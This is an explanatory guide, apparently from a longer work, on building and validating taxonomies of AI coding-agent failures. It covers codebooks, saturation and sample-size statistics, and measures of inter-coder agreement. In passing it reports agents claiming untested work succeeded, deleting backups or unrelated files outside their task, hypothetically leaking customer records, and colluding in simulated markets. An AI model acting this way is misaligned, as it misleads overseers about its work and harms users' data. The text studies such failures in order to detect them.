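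Qualitative researchers call the complete record of such decisions an audit trail. *Perspectives, perceived self-efficacy, and preparedness of newly qualified physicians*, a study of palliative care, relied on a single coder, who recorded more than 1,300 memos to make each decision traceable. A trail is especially important with one coder because there is no second set of labels to compare with the first. With two coders, the trail should also include their disagreements. *Constructing a competency model for family education guidance among rural teachers* kept differing interpretations on record until the team had discussed them.

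The company can fairly test its trail by checking whether an outsider could pick the search run, see that R.K. marked it under version 1, find the memo of 14 May and see that the mark was gone in version 2. When a coder names the cause of a failure, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also calls for a record of the evidence, the plausible alternatives, and the reviewer's confidence and identity. These records let an outsider find poor decisions but don't prevent them.

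### From memos to nine categories

*AgentRx* followed most of these steps with real agents. Its three annotators defined a failure as any point where an agent made no progress towards a correct outcome. They wrote a memo on each failure before looking for the critical failure, the earliest one from which the run never recovered. They stopped when new transcripts showed no new kinds of failure, although this rule is difficult to apply.

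Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced the dataset's first release, describes 115 failed runs from three sources: τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service tasks; Flash, which works through incidents in cloud services; and Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. The latest version has 170 failed runs in 11 task settings. Of these, 125 come from the same three sources, and 45 come from MAST and Who&When, two earlier collections of failed agent runs that also cover software development and mathematics.

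The annotators settled on nine categories and froze the definitions before they coded the 45 additional runs, which served as a check on whether the categories would transfer. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of critical failures:

| Category | What it covers | 125 runs from the three original sources | 45 additional runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | Skipping required steps or adding unplanned ones | 26 | 15 |
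| Invention of new information | Making up, changing or omitting information without grounds | 9 | 8 |
| Invalid invocation | Calling a tool in the wrong form | 0 | 1 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Drawing a wrong conclusion from a result | 37 | 15 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstanding the goal and planning for the wrong one | 10 | 3 |
| Under-specified user intent | Lacking information needed for the task | 21 | 0 |
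| Intent not supported | Having no tool for the request | 5 | 1 |
| Guardrails triggered | Meeting a safety rule or an access block | 9 | 1 |
| System failure | Meeting a connection or service fault | 8 | 0 |

Of the 45 additional runs, 44 fit the nine categories, but 30 of those fall into just two broad categories. Two other categories have no cases, and three have one each. The check therefore supports the broad categories much better than the narrow ones.

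"Invalid invocation" never appears as a critical failure in the 125 runs from the original sources. It is probably in the codebook because the annotators had marked every failure, including errors the agents recovered from. If they had started with only critical failures, they might not have created the category.

### Causes, overlaps and leftovers

The hardest choice is often whether a code should name a cause or a symptom. Two careful readings of one Who&When run placed the failure at very different steps. The original label put it at step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't open the documents it needed. *AgentRx* moved it to step 33. The coordinating agent had worked around the early problem by passing the job to a file-reading agent, which then looked for the downloaded file at a path that didn't exist.

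*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* offers a test for such cases. If the suspected step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same, could the later failure still have happened in the same way? If it clearly couldn't, the step is a plausible cause. If it could, the step is probably a symptom, or the transcript doesn't show enough to decide. The monograph codes causes because counting every symptom gives too much weight to long runs. In the *AgentRx* data, for example, annotators marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, against 52 in 39 τ-bench runs. In one Magentic-One run, they wrote the same sentence at eight steps, each time because the web agent had not found information for the right date.

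Coding only causes would not work for the company, though, because it wants to know how often the agent makes unsupported claims, whatever triggers them. If `pytest` had been installed in the login run, the agent would probably have had a real result to report. By the test above, the missing command is therefore the cause and the unsupported claim is a symptom, so coding only causes would leave the claim out of the counts. The claim needs its own code, and R.K. can record the missing command beside it as a condition.

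The company also has to decide whether its codes may overlap. *AgentRx* allows exactly one category for the critical failure and settles close calls with yes-or-no questions. Before choosing "invalid invocation", for example, the coder has to find an explicit error about the form of the tool call and rule out a network fault. Exclusive categories give shares that add up to 100%, which is convenient for a chart of root causes, but the coder has to pick one when a run contains both an unsupported claim and a deletion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests using one primary code for the counts and as many descriptive tags as are useful. The company's two codes answer separate questions, so marking each one yes or no is simpler.

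The depth of the hierarchy depends on which differences the company will act on. Under the *AgentRx* categories, an agent that ignores an instruction to run the tests and an agent that deletes backups without being asked could both receive "instruction or plan adherence", because the category covers both missed and unplanned steps. That may be good enough for comparing agents in general, but for this company it would hide the rare deletions among the more common skipped tests. If the codes are split too finely, however, one such as "deletes backups because the disk is full" may never apply to a second case.

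*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends roughly five to ten classes, divided by the evidence needed to investigate them. It warns against grouping planning, execution and self-diagnosis failures under "reasoning failure", because the combined count would give little guidance on which part of a run to repair. Two levels are probably enough here, with narrow codes for counting and a few categories that group them for reporting.

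Some failures will not fit any code on the list. An "other" code keeps coders from forcing these failures into the nearest category and inflating its count, but it works only if coders also describe what they saw. In *AgentRx*, a language model assigns labels using a checklist that ends with "Inconclusive", which the model is told to choose sparingly and always with a custom name for the failure. The company could reread its "other" cases every few weeks and create a new code when several look alike. It should keep "other" cases separate from unclear ones, where the transcript lacks the evidence for a decision. In unclear cases, R.K. should note what was missing, such as a list of the files that existed before the run, so that the company can start recording it.

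### When judging changes the criteria

R.K. changed the definition because of what the transcripts contained. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to judge outputs, but judging outputs changes their criteria. The researchers watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Eight worked on a task where the model had to pick out well-known people, organisations and other entities from tweets.

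Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people began with the rule that every entity had to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. It was also unclear whether it was acceptable for the model to list "Nike" if a tweet contained "#Nike". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

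The most troubling observation for a codebook is that one participant twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. A coder who does this will look reliable because the labels match, even though the coder no longer accepts the rule behind them.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. The study can't settle this, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and only three of the nine went back to revise their criteria after a full round. Still, a new model or prompt will probably produce failures that the current definitions don't fit well.

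When criteria change partway through grading, Shankar and colleagues suggest going back and grading again, as a teacher might after adjusting a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. Qualitative researchers also number the versions of their codebooks. Virginia Tech's teaching page *codebook and team coding* tells coders to raise the version number and log every change, then continue with new transcripts until the codebook stabilises.

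Suppose R.K. had coded 60 transcripts under version 1 and marked 18 of them as "success without tests". Under version 2, four transcripts with honest admissions lose that label, and six with partial or outdated tests gain it. The total rises from 18 to 20, but 10 of the 60 labels have changed. If R.K. kept the version 1 labels for the first 60 and coded the other 140 under version 2, the final total would mix two definitions, and nobody could tell from the number alone.

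After narrowing a code's definition, R.K. needs to check only the transcripts that already carry the code, but widening it means going back to those that don't, which are usually far more numerous. Searching the open codes for "running one test file" finds some of the likely cases without a full rereading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the old labels next to the new ones so that changes remain visible, and R.K. should do the same. It adds that if a team has checked a language model's labels against those of experts, revising a definition invalidates the agreement estimate for that category.

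Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote the monograph, revised a taxonomy for experimental agent runs several times. An early version left out failures that dominated the project's own transcripts, although public taxonomies covered related categories. The third revision came from annotating those transcripts, and it separated failures along more dimensions. This is one person's account of one project, but it supports building the list from a project's own transcripts before borrowing one. As Jarmak acknowledges, the published files contain no annotations, so outsiders can't reproduce the category counts.

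The codebook has to stay fixed while failures are counted. Once new transcripts no longer change it, the company might freeze version 4, recode the earlier transcripts and apply the same definitions to a fresh sample. If the agent then does something nobody has seen before, such as emailing a customer's records to a stranger, the coder puts it under "other" with a full description. The company should deal with the leak at once, but the new code can wait for version 5.

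## How many transcripts are enough?

The company plans to freeze its codebook once new transcripts stop changing it. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation, and it is their usual reason for stopping. Declaring saturation means predicting that the unread transcripts won't change the codebook either. How far the company can trust that prediction depends mostly on how rare a failure it needs to catch.

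### What saturation means

Glaser and Strauss introduced the term "saturation" in 1967 for a single category in a developing theory. A category is saturated when further data no longer help the researcher develop its properties. The researcher is supposed to seek out groups that differ as much as possible before reaching that conclusion, so reading fifty similar attempts at one bug and finding nothing new would not show that a category is saturated.

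The word "saturation" has since picked up other meanings, which *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) traces through the literature. Many authors now use it to mean only that no new codes are appearing. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) adds the stricter test that further data bring no new understanding of the codes already found.

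The company could pass these tests at very different times. After 100 transcripts, it may have a code for every failure it has seen, but it may need many more to learn all the forms of "unsupported test claim", such as a claim based on tests that ran before the last edit. A theory without gaps would also have to explain why the agent admitted the missing tests in the search run but not in the login run. The company doesn't need that explanation to count failures, but whoever repairs the agent will probably want it.

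Saunders and colleagues also describe researchers who start with fixed codes and collect data until each code has enough examples. This can be useful for training coders, but it doesn't reveal failures missing from the list.

Their main criticism applies to every version. A researcher who declares saturation is making a claim about data they haven't seen, and can test it only by examining more. Some studies do this half-heartedly, such as one that declared saturation after ten interviews and then held two more to make sure. The company can test the claim more easily because its unread transcripts already exist.

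### Twelve interviews, or nine, or twenty-four

Researchers who want a specific sample size often cite *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006). Guest and colleagues analysed interviews with 60 women in Ghana and Nigeria about how people discuss sex and how honestly they answer surveys. They coded the interviews in batches of six and recorded every change to the codebook. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) had appeared by the sixth interview and 100 (92%) by the twelfth. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more. Guest and colleagues concluded that twelve interviews should usually be enough to understand experiences shared by a group of fairly similar people.

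The 92% is a share of the codes found in 30 interviews, so it can't show how many codes another 30 Ghanaian interviews would have added. Rare codes also took longer to appear. After twelve interviews, Guest and colleagues had found 97% of the codes that were most common across all 60 interviews, but only 82% of the least common.

Hennink and colleagues studied 25 interviews with patients of an HIV clinic in Atlanta. Nine interviews were enough to find the range of issues, but understanding them fully took 16 to 24. Braun and Clarke note in *To saturate or not to saturate?* that some of the rarer, more abstract codes were never fully understood.

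*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) gives further reason to doubt that twelve is enough. It re-examined five studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. Researchers had used 90% of the codes within the first 15 to 23 interviews, but new ones kept appearing until the last interview or close to it. Of these late codes, 44% to 64% applied to only one interview. Squire and colleagues reasonably conclude that 90% may be a good enough target, but it may not be for a failure taxonomy, since the missing 10% could include the deletions.

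There are good reasons not to apply any of these numbers to transcripts. Guest and colleagues asked every woman the same questions in the same order, and they warn that the saturation point would otherwise keep shifting. Nobody can put the same questions to a coding agent's past runs, so a failure appears only if a run happened to create the conditions for it. For example, the disk has to fill up before the agent can delete backups to make room. A person can also describe something that happened once in ten years, while a transcript covers a single run. Finally, the first six interviews yielded more than 13 new codes each, whereas many transcripts contain no failures.

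### The chance of missing a failure

For transcripts it is better to calculate. Suppose a failure has prevalence *p*. A transcript drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, two transcripts are both free of it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* transcripts with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

This is the chance that someone reads *n* transcripts and never meets the failure.

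| Prevalence | Chance of missing it in 20 transcripts | In 100 | In 200 | Transcripts needed for a 5% chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 96% | 82% | 67% | about 1,500 |

One company's agent deleted unrelated files in 10 of 5,000 runs, or 0.2%. Reading 1,500 randomly chosen transcripts at ten minutes each would take 250 hours and turn up about three of these runs. Starting with the runs that contain delete commands takes far less time, but that only works for failures someone has already thought of.

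Squire and colleagues describe a similar calculation that Galvin proposed for interviews, and note that it assumes the researcher already knows which themes exist and how common they are. The company can avoid this assumption by choosing *p* itself. It decides how rare a failure can be before it is willing to miss it, then reads enough transcripts to be likely to find a failure of that frequency.

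The table's figures are optimistic because they don't account for the similarity between attempts at the same bug. Take a failure that happens every time on 2% of bugs and never on the others. If the company reads 200 transcripts from only 20 bugs, its chance of missing the failure is 67% rather than 2%, the same as if it had read only 20 transcripts from different bugs. The figures also assume that readers notice every failure in the transcripts they read. If they overlook half of the deletions, they need about 3,000 transcripts instead of the table's 1,500.

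It also deals with only one kind of failure at a time. Suppose there are ten kinds, each occurring independently in 2% of transcripts. After 149 transcripts, the chance of missing any particular kind is 5%, but the chance of missing at least one of the ten is about 40%. Reducing that 40% to 5% takes about 260 transcripts.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a failure that nobody has seen. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If none of 200 random transcripts shows the agent emailing customer records to strangers, the company can be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 1.5% of runs. That still allows for up to 75 cases in 5,000 runs. To lower the limit to one run in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 random transcripts without a case.

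The rule of three is also a decent test of saturation. The company freezes its codebook, draws 100 fresh transcripts at random and looks for failures that no code covers. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of transcripts contain a new kind of failure. It has to fix the batch size beforehand, because a reader who stops whenever new failures stop appearing for a while will sometimes mistake a chance gap for saturation.

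### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists counting species have a similar problem, because a survey may miss the rarest ones. Their estimates rely on the species seen only once or twice, and the company can do the same with failures. Suppose 200 random transcripts have yielded 20 categories, of which 6 occurred in only one transcript and 3 in exactly two.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the expected number of new categories in the next transcript. If we read the 200 transcripts in random order, the last one adds a new category only if it contains one of the 6 categories that appear in no other transcript. Averaged over all possible orders, the last transcript adds 6/200 = 0.03 new categories. The next unread transcript should add about as many, or roughly one new category per 33 transcripts.

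The statistician Anne Chao's estimators concern the total. In the usual form,

estimated total = categories seen + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)

which here gives 20 + 36/6 = 26. A small correction for the number of transcripts hardly changes this.

The formula follows from assuming that all the rare failure categories are equally common, each appearing λ times on average in a sample of this size. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the numbers of categories seen never, once and twice should be in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In the example λ is 1, so 6 categories seen once and 3 seen twice correspond to 6 not seen. If some categories are much rarer than others, more will be missing, so 26 is best read as a minimum.

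This minimum is also unstable, because a single coding decision can change it by several categories. If one of the 6 categories seen in only one transcript had turned up in a second, the estimate would be 20 + 25/8, or about 23. If a coder had withdrawn one label from a category seen twice, it would be 20 + 49/4, or about 32.

Both estimates assume random, independent draws from a collection that stays the same, so they aren't valid for transcripts chosen because they looked interesting. They also assume that coders categorize failures consistently. If one coder writes "deletes backups" and another writes "removes archive" for the same behaviour, the list gains two categories seen once and both estimates rise. Putting every unusual failure into "other" lowers both estimates. Neither estimate shows what the missing failures are, or whether they matter more than the 20 on the list.

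### The 100-trace rule

Husain and Shankar advise engineers to keep reading until new traces reveal no new kinds of failure, and to review at least 100. They describe their guide as strong opinions, not universal truths, and offer the number as a rule of thumb without citing a test of it. The number suits their purpose of helping a team decide what to fix first, because 100 transcripts will almost certainly include any failure that affects one conversation in ten, and probably one that affects one in fifty. But rare, serious failures may well not appear in a sample that small, so a team that stops there shouldn't describe its list as complete.

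Hennink and colleagues describe a more explicit stopping rule from Francis and colleagues, who analyse ten interviews, then continue until three in a row add nothing new, and graph the running total as evidence. Three is far too few for transcripts, because if one transcript in five still contained something new, three in a row would contain nothing new about half the time. AutoTraceGT, a system in which language models do the coding, applies a stopping rule automatically.

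### Saturation without a curve

Published taxonomies often provide less information than that. A recent example is A2-Failures, which Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues presented in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). They studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent bargaining with a seller's, and sorted the agents' failures into 20 kinds in four categories. Their dataset is unusually large, with more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios.

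Programs first tagged events such as which other agents an agent had contacted. The researchers then used open coding on the behaviour, merging and refining tags "until saturation". They write that the taxonomy "stabilized" across their runs but is not exhaustive. They report no saturation curve, stopping rule or count of new codes per round, and it is unclear whether "stabilized" refers to the four categories or the 20 kinds. Broad categories settle much sooner than specific ones. Guest and colleagues thought that six interviews already contained the basic elements of their four overarching themes.

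The number of runs also doesn't show whether there are enough transcripts. Many runs repeat a scenario with a different model or setup, and the scenarios are unevenly spread, with 224 on legal work and only 10 on security incidents. A failure that would occur in a fifth of security scenarios has an 11% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automated tagging because of the scale, and that it may have missed failures.

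None of this makes the 20 kinds of failure wrong. The paper supports them with excerpts from the transcripts, and its claims concern which failures occur, not how often. But readers have to trust its claim of saturation. The researchers could easily add a curve by putting the runs in random order and plotting how many kinds of failure had appeared after each one. They could repeat this for several orders so that the shape didn't depend on a single ordering. They could also report how many kinds occurred only once or twice. They have released their run logs, so someone else could code a sample and plot the curve.

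### Can a taxonomy saturate at all?

Braun and Clarke think saturation makes little sense for reflexive thematic analysis, their own version of the method, in which the researcher's interpretation keeps reshaping the codes. In their view, researchers create meaning by interpreting the data rather than finding it there. A researcher who returns to the same interviews may always see something new, so when to stop is a judgement that depends on the purpose of the analysis. They accept that saturation is consistent with approaches that fix a codebook and measure agreement between coders, but worry that such approaches produce superficial codes.

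Once the company has frozen its definition of "deletion outside the task", a second reader can check whether a transcript contains one. It then makes sense to ask how many kinds of failure remain unseen, but only within the frozen codebook. A flat curve is evidence that new codes have become rare, but it isn't evidence that the definitions are good. R.K. arrived at version 2 of "unsupported test claim" by reconsidering five runs, and reading another thousand might never have prompted that change.

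The number of transcripts needed also depends on how detailed the categories are. Guest and colleagues mention some researchers with more than 500 codes and others with four or five themes, who would reach saturation at different times. Braun and Clarke add that saturation is virtually inevitable if the interview questions become the themes. If a company starts with "planning errors", "tool errors" and "other errors", every transcript will fit, but the company will learn very little from that.

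### When the agent changes

Every figure so far describes the collection the transcripts came from. If the company switches to a new model, the 200 transcripts it has read no longer give an upper bound on how often the new agent might leak customer records. If it gives the agent an email tool, the agent could leak records by email, which was impossible before.

In A2-Failures, models acted for buyers in simulated car markets. When their instructions encouraged collusion, some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. Without that encouragement, none colluded, so someone who read only the ordinary runs could have collected thousands of them without needing a code for collusion. Team size also mattered. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents in larger teams more often filed their work before the others had replied.

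The figures from *AgentRx* support the same conclusion. Its first 125 runs contained critical failures in eight categories, each of which occurred at least five times. Because no category occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new category is zero. Yet two critical failures in the 45 runs added from other collections fell outside the eight categories. The estimate was for more runs of the same systems, and the added runs came from different systems.

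Sometimes a change makes little difference, as when Guest and colleagues went from their Ghanaian interviews to their Nigerian ones, but the only way to know is to read new transcripts. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 fresh traces after a new model, a changed prompt, a new feature or a major bug fix, and 10 to 20 unusual ones a week between such changes. The company needn't start its codebook again each time. It can apply the frozen version to 100 random transcripts from the new agent and see what ends up under "other". If four transcripts there each show a different new failure, the next 100 will probably bring several more, and the company should reopen the codebook.

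## How much do coders agree, and what does their agreement show?

So far R.K. has coded the company's transcripts alone. Before anyone relies on the counts, the company wants to know whether another person using the same codebook would assign the same labels. It asks a colleague, M.T., to code some of the transcripts without seeing R.K.'s work. Calculating their agreement takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, but the result is harder to interpret because it depends on the formula, how common the failure is, and what the coders did before anyone compared their labels.

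### Five measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of decisions on which the coders give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two coders who each marked 90% of transcripts "no" at random would agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. Let *p*ₒ be the share of transcripts on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

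κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa divides the coders' improvement on chance agreement by the largest improvement they could have made. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. It is meant for two coders who both label every transcript.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. It measures agreement on each transcript as the share of coder pairs that agree, and it calculates chance agreement from all the coders' pooled labels. Different people can code different transcripts, as long as each transcript gets the same number of coders.

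Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled their labels among the transcripts. It can handle missing labels and ordered scales. If R.K. and M.T. rated the harm of each deletion from 1 to 5, alpha could count a 1 against a 5 as a much larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5, whereas ordinary kappa counts the two equally.

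Jaccard overlap is the number of items that both coders marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. It doesn't correct for chance agreement, but it is useful when nobody can count the items that both coders rightly left unmarked, as when coders search long transcripts for failures. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of "implicit failures" in multi-agent runs, two people checked 45 runs for failures that the existing labels had missed. They found 21 between them, but only five were on both people's lists, an overlap of 5/21, or 0.24. Jaccard overlap also works for sets of codes. If R.K. gives a transcript two codes and M.T. gives it only one of those two, the overlap is 0.5.

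Apart from the Jaccard row, this table follows the rules that Caban (2026) gives in *Measurement Without Validity*, a study of reliability in agent evaluation:

| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two coders label every transcript, using unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more coders per transcript, always the same number, using unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some labels are missing, or the number of coders varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
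| Coders use an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal distances, or weighted kappa for two coders |
| Coders mark passages or choose sets of codes | Jaccard overlap |

### Two codes with 94% agreement

Suppose R.K. and M.T. both code 100 transcripts that contain a delete command, each from a different bug. They answer yes or no for each of the company's two main codes:

| | Deletion outside the task | Unsupported test claim |
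|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 3 | 47 |
| Both say no | 91 | 47 |
| Only R.K. says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only M.T. says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Each coder marks a deletion in 6 of the 100 transcripts. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of transcripts and both say no in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, for a total chance agreement of about 88.7%. They agreed 5.3 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is 5.3/11.3 = 0.47. For test claims, each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88.

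Six disagreements lower kappa much more in one column than in the other, and the lower kappa reflects a real problem. When one coder marks a deletion, the other agrees only half the time. If the company acted on R.K.'s labels alone, it would investigate six transcripts, and M.T. would see nothing wrong with three of them. Most of the 94% agreement comes from transcripts in which the agent plainly deleted nothing it shouldn't have.

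Kappa also depends on the sample, so it isn't a fixed property of a codebook. A random sample of 100 of the 5,000 transcripts would most likely contain no wrongful deletion. If both coders said no every time, chance agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two people labelled the causes of failure in 12 runs, and neither marked a hallucination as decisive in any run. Their raw agreement on that label was high, but kappa was undefined, and these runs can't show whether the two would recognise a decisive hallucination.

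### A figure for each code, with an interval

If the company pooled its two codes into 200 decisions, agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.85, well above the average of 0.47 and 0.88 (about 0.67). Pooling makes chance agreement look lower than it is for a rare code, so the coders get credit for knowing that deletions are rare and untested claims are common. Someone who saw only the pooled kappa would not know that the deletion labels are unreliable.

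High percent agreement can also accompany a low kappa in real data. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), two language models sorted 10,000 chatbot conversations into types of failure. For "the confidence trap", in which a user accepts wrong information that the chatbot states with certainty, the models agreed on 97% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.92. For "the drift", in which a conversation loses its connection to the user's goal, they agreed on 94%, but kappa was only 0.32. If both models used the drift label equally often, then when one applied it, the other did so only about a third of the time. Kappa was 0.81 when all the codes were pooled, but averaged 0.60 across the separate codes.

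Potts and Sudhof reply that they study broad patterns, so percentage agreement matters most to them. That is reasonable for common failures, but I would not trust these labels to compare how much conversations drift in different subject areas.

Each kappa should also have a confidence interval. With the usual large-sample formula, the 95% interval for test claims runs from about 0.79 to 0.97. For deletions it runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the coders' agreement could be close to chance or quite high. Coding more transcripts would narrow that interval mainly by adding deletions, so the company could have both people code all 250 transcripts that contain a delete command. If some of these are repeated attempts at the same bug, it should calculate the interval by resampling bugs rather than individual transcripts.

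### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: "fair" above 0.21, "moderate" above 0.41 and "substantial" above 0.61. Caban points out that this scale came from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), a library handout, uses some of the same labels for different ranges, calling 0.41 to 0.60 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "moderate". R.K. and M.T.'s agreement on deletions is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but "fair" on the handout's.

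Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter and more closely tied to a use. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.800 for reliable conclusions and treats 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban builds on this and proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. These thresholds are still conventions, and it is more useful for the company to ask how disagreements would affect its use of the results. A kappa of 0.47 is tolerable if someone will check every transcript that either coder marked as a suspected deletion. It is far too low if the company wants to report that a new model deletes files half as often as the old one.

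A low figure may mean a coder was careless, but it often means the definition is unclear. Caban describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of chatbot responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, which is less agreement than chance would produce. Caban concludes that researchers in this position should define more precisely what they are measuring, not lower the threshold. If the six disputed deletions all involve cache folders that the software rebuilds automatically, M.T. and R.K. can add a rule about caches to the next version of the codebook.

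Sometimes a better definition won't resolve a disagreement between coders. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement about why agents failed as information worth keeping, because complex technical failures can support more than one diagnosis. The Who&When run that one team blamed on step 3 and another on step 33 is probably such a case. The company might keep both readings for a code about causes, but it should expect coders to settle whether the agent deleted a particular file.

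### Fresh transcripts, before any discussion

To measure how consistently people apply the codebook, the company has to freeze it, draw transcripts that neither coder has discussed, and calculate agreement before the coders compare labels. If R.K. and M.T. settled all their disagreements first, they could report 100% agreement however differently they had originally applied the codebook. If discussion after the calculation changes a definition, the figure applies only to the old version, and the company has to test the new version on another batch of transcripts.

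Discussion is still a good way to produce labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people divided up failed runs and identified the agent and step responsible for each failure. They reviewed uncertain cases together, checked some of one another's work and discussed inconsistencies until they agreed. The resulting labels may well be better than any one person's. But because the process required agreement, the final agreement doesn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same step.

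In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently coded each of 536 failed runs, and a fourth then examined the full record and decided the final label. Each label included the set of categories, the main category and where the failure occurred. The final label fully matched all three coders in 35% of cases and none of them in 19%. The fourth coder also added 123 category labels that none of the three had proposed and removed 69 others, including 16 that all three had supported. So the fourth coder reread the evidence instead of counting votes. This may have improved the labels, but agreement among the first three therefore doesn't measure the reliability of the published data. To measure that, a second person would have to do the fourth coder's job so that the results could be compared.

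Coders should also work without seeing existing labels. When the two people in *MASIF* reviewed 73 failures that a language model had already marked, both kept 64 of them. When they looked for further failures on their own, their lists overlapped by only 0.24. Accepting a plausible label is much easier than finding the failure unaided, so agreement on existing labels doesn't show that coders would agree without them.

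### How Berkeley researchers built MAST

The best-known taxonomy of agent failures is a good test of these rules. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a task. In one of them, ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, programmer and tester of a small software company. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories:

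| Category | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 5 | Repeating steps that are already complete |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 6 | One agent does not tell another what format a username needs, so logins keep failing |
| Task verification | 3 | A reviewer checks that a chess program compiles but not that it follows the rules of chess |

Six experts began with about 150 transcripts from five systems, which they chose by theoretical sampling. They used open coding, constant comparison and memos, and stopped when further analysis gave no new insights. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, so if the experts divided them up and spent about 120 hours in total, they covered roughly 300 lines a minute. They must have skimmed a lot, which makes it easier to miss subtle failures such as an unsupported claim in the middle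 of a run.

Three annotators then tested the draft in three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five transcripts, discussed their disagreements, and added, removed, merged or redefined failure modes. The discussions took about ten hours in total. The annotators then tried the finished taxonomy on two systems that had not been used to build it.

| Round | Transcripts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
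| 1 | 5 from the original collection | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 from the original collection | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5 from the original collection | 0.84 |
| Unseen systems | about 6 | 0.79 |

In the first round, three annotators agreed only a little better than chance, even though experts had spent more than a hundred hours on the draft. The rise to 0.92 suggests that the discussion helped a great deal, but each round used five transcripts, so an easier batch could explain part of the rise.

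### What the 0.88 averages

The paper's abstract reports a kappa of 0.88, which Cemri and colleagues describe as the average of "the final rounds" (0.92 and 0.84). Including the first round would lower it to 0.67. Leaving that round out is fair because it tested a draft that the team later changed, but the same is true of the second round. In the team's released labels, the codebook has 18 failure modes in the first round, 17 in the next two, and 14 only in the last. The 0.79 on unseen systems is therefore probably the only agreement figure for the 14 modes now in use.

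The test on new systems is also the best evidence in the paper because the annotators had not seen those systems before. The 15 transcripts in the first three rounds came from the collection that the experts had already studied, so the annotators may have recognised some of them. They applied the taxonomy to the new systems without changing it, and a kappa of 0.79 under those conditions is a good result. But the sample is very small. Cemri and colleagues count 21 transcripts with labels from three people, which leaves about six for this test.

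Agreement on 15 transcripts can show that three experts, after ten hours of discussion, understand the common failure modes in much the same way, but not that they agree on every mode. Withholding information, for example, accounts for 0.85% of the labels in the project's larger dataset. Even if transcripts there averaged five labels each, only about 4% would contain this failure, and a random sample of 15 would more likely than not contain no example. A single kappa for the whole taxonomy also can't show which of the 14 modes coders confuse.

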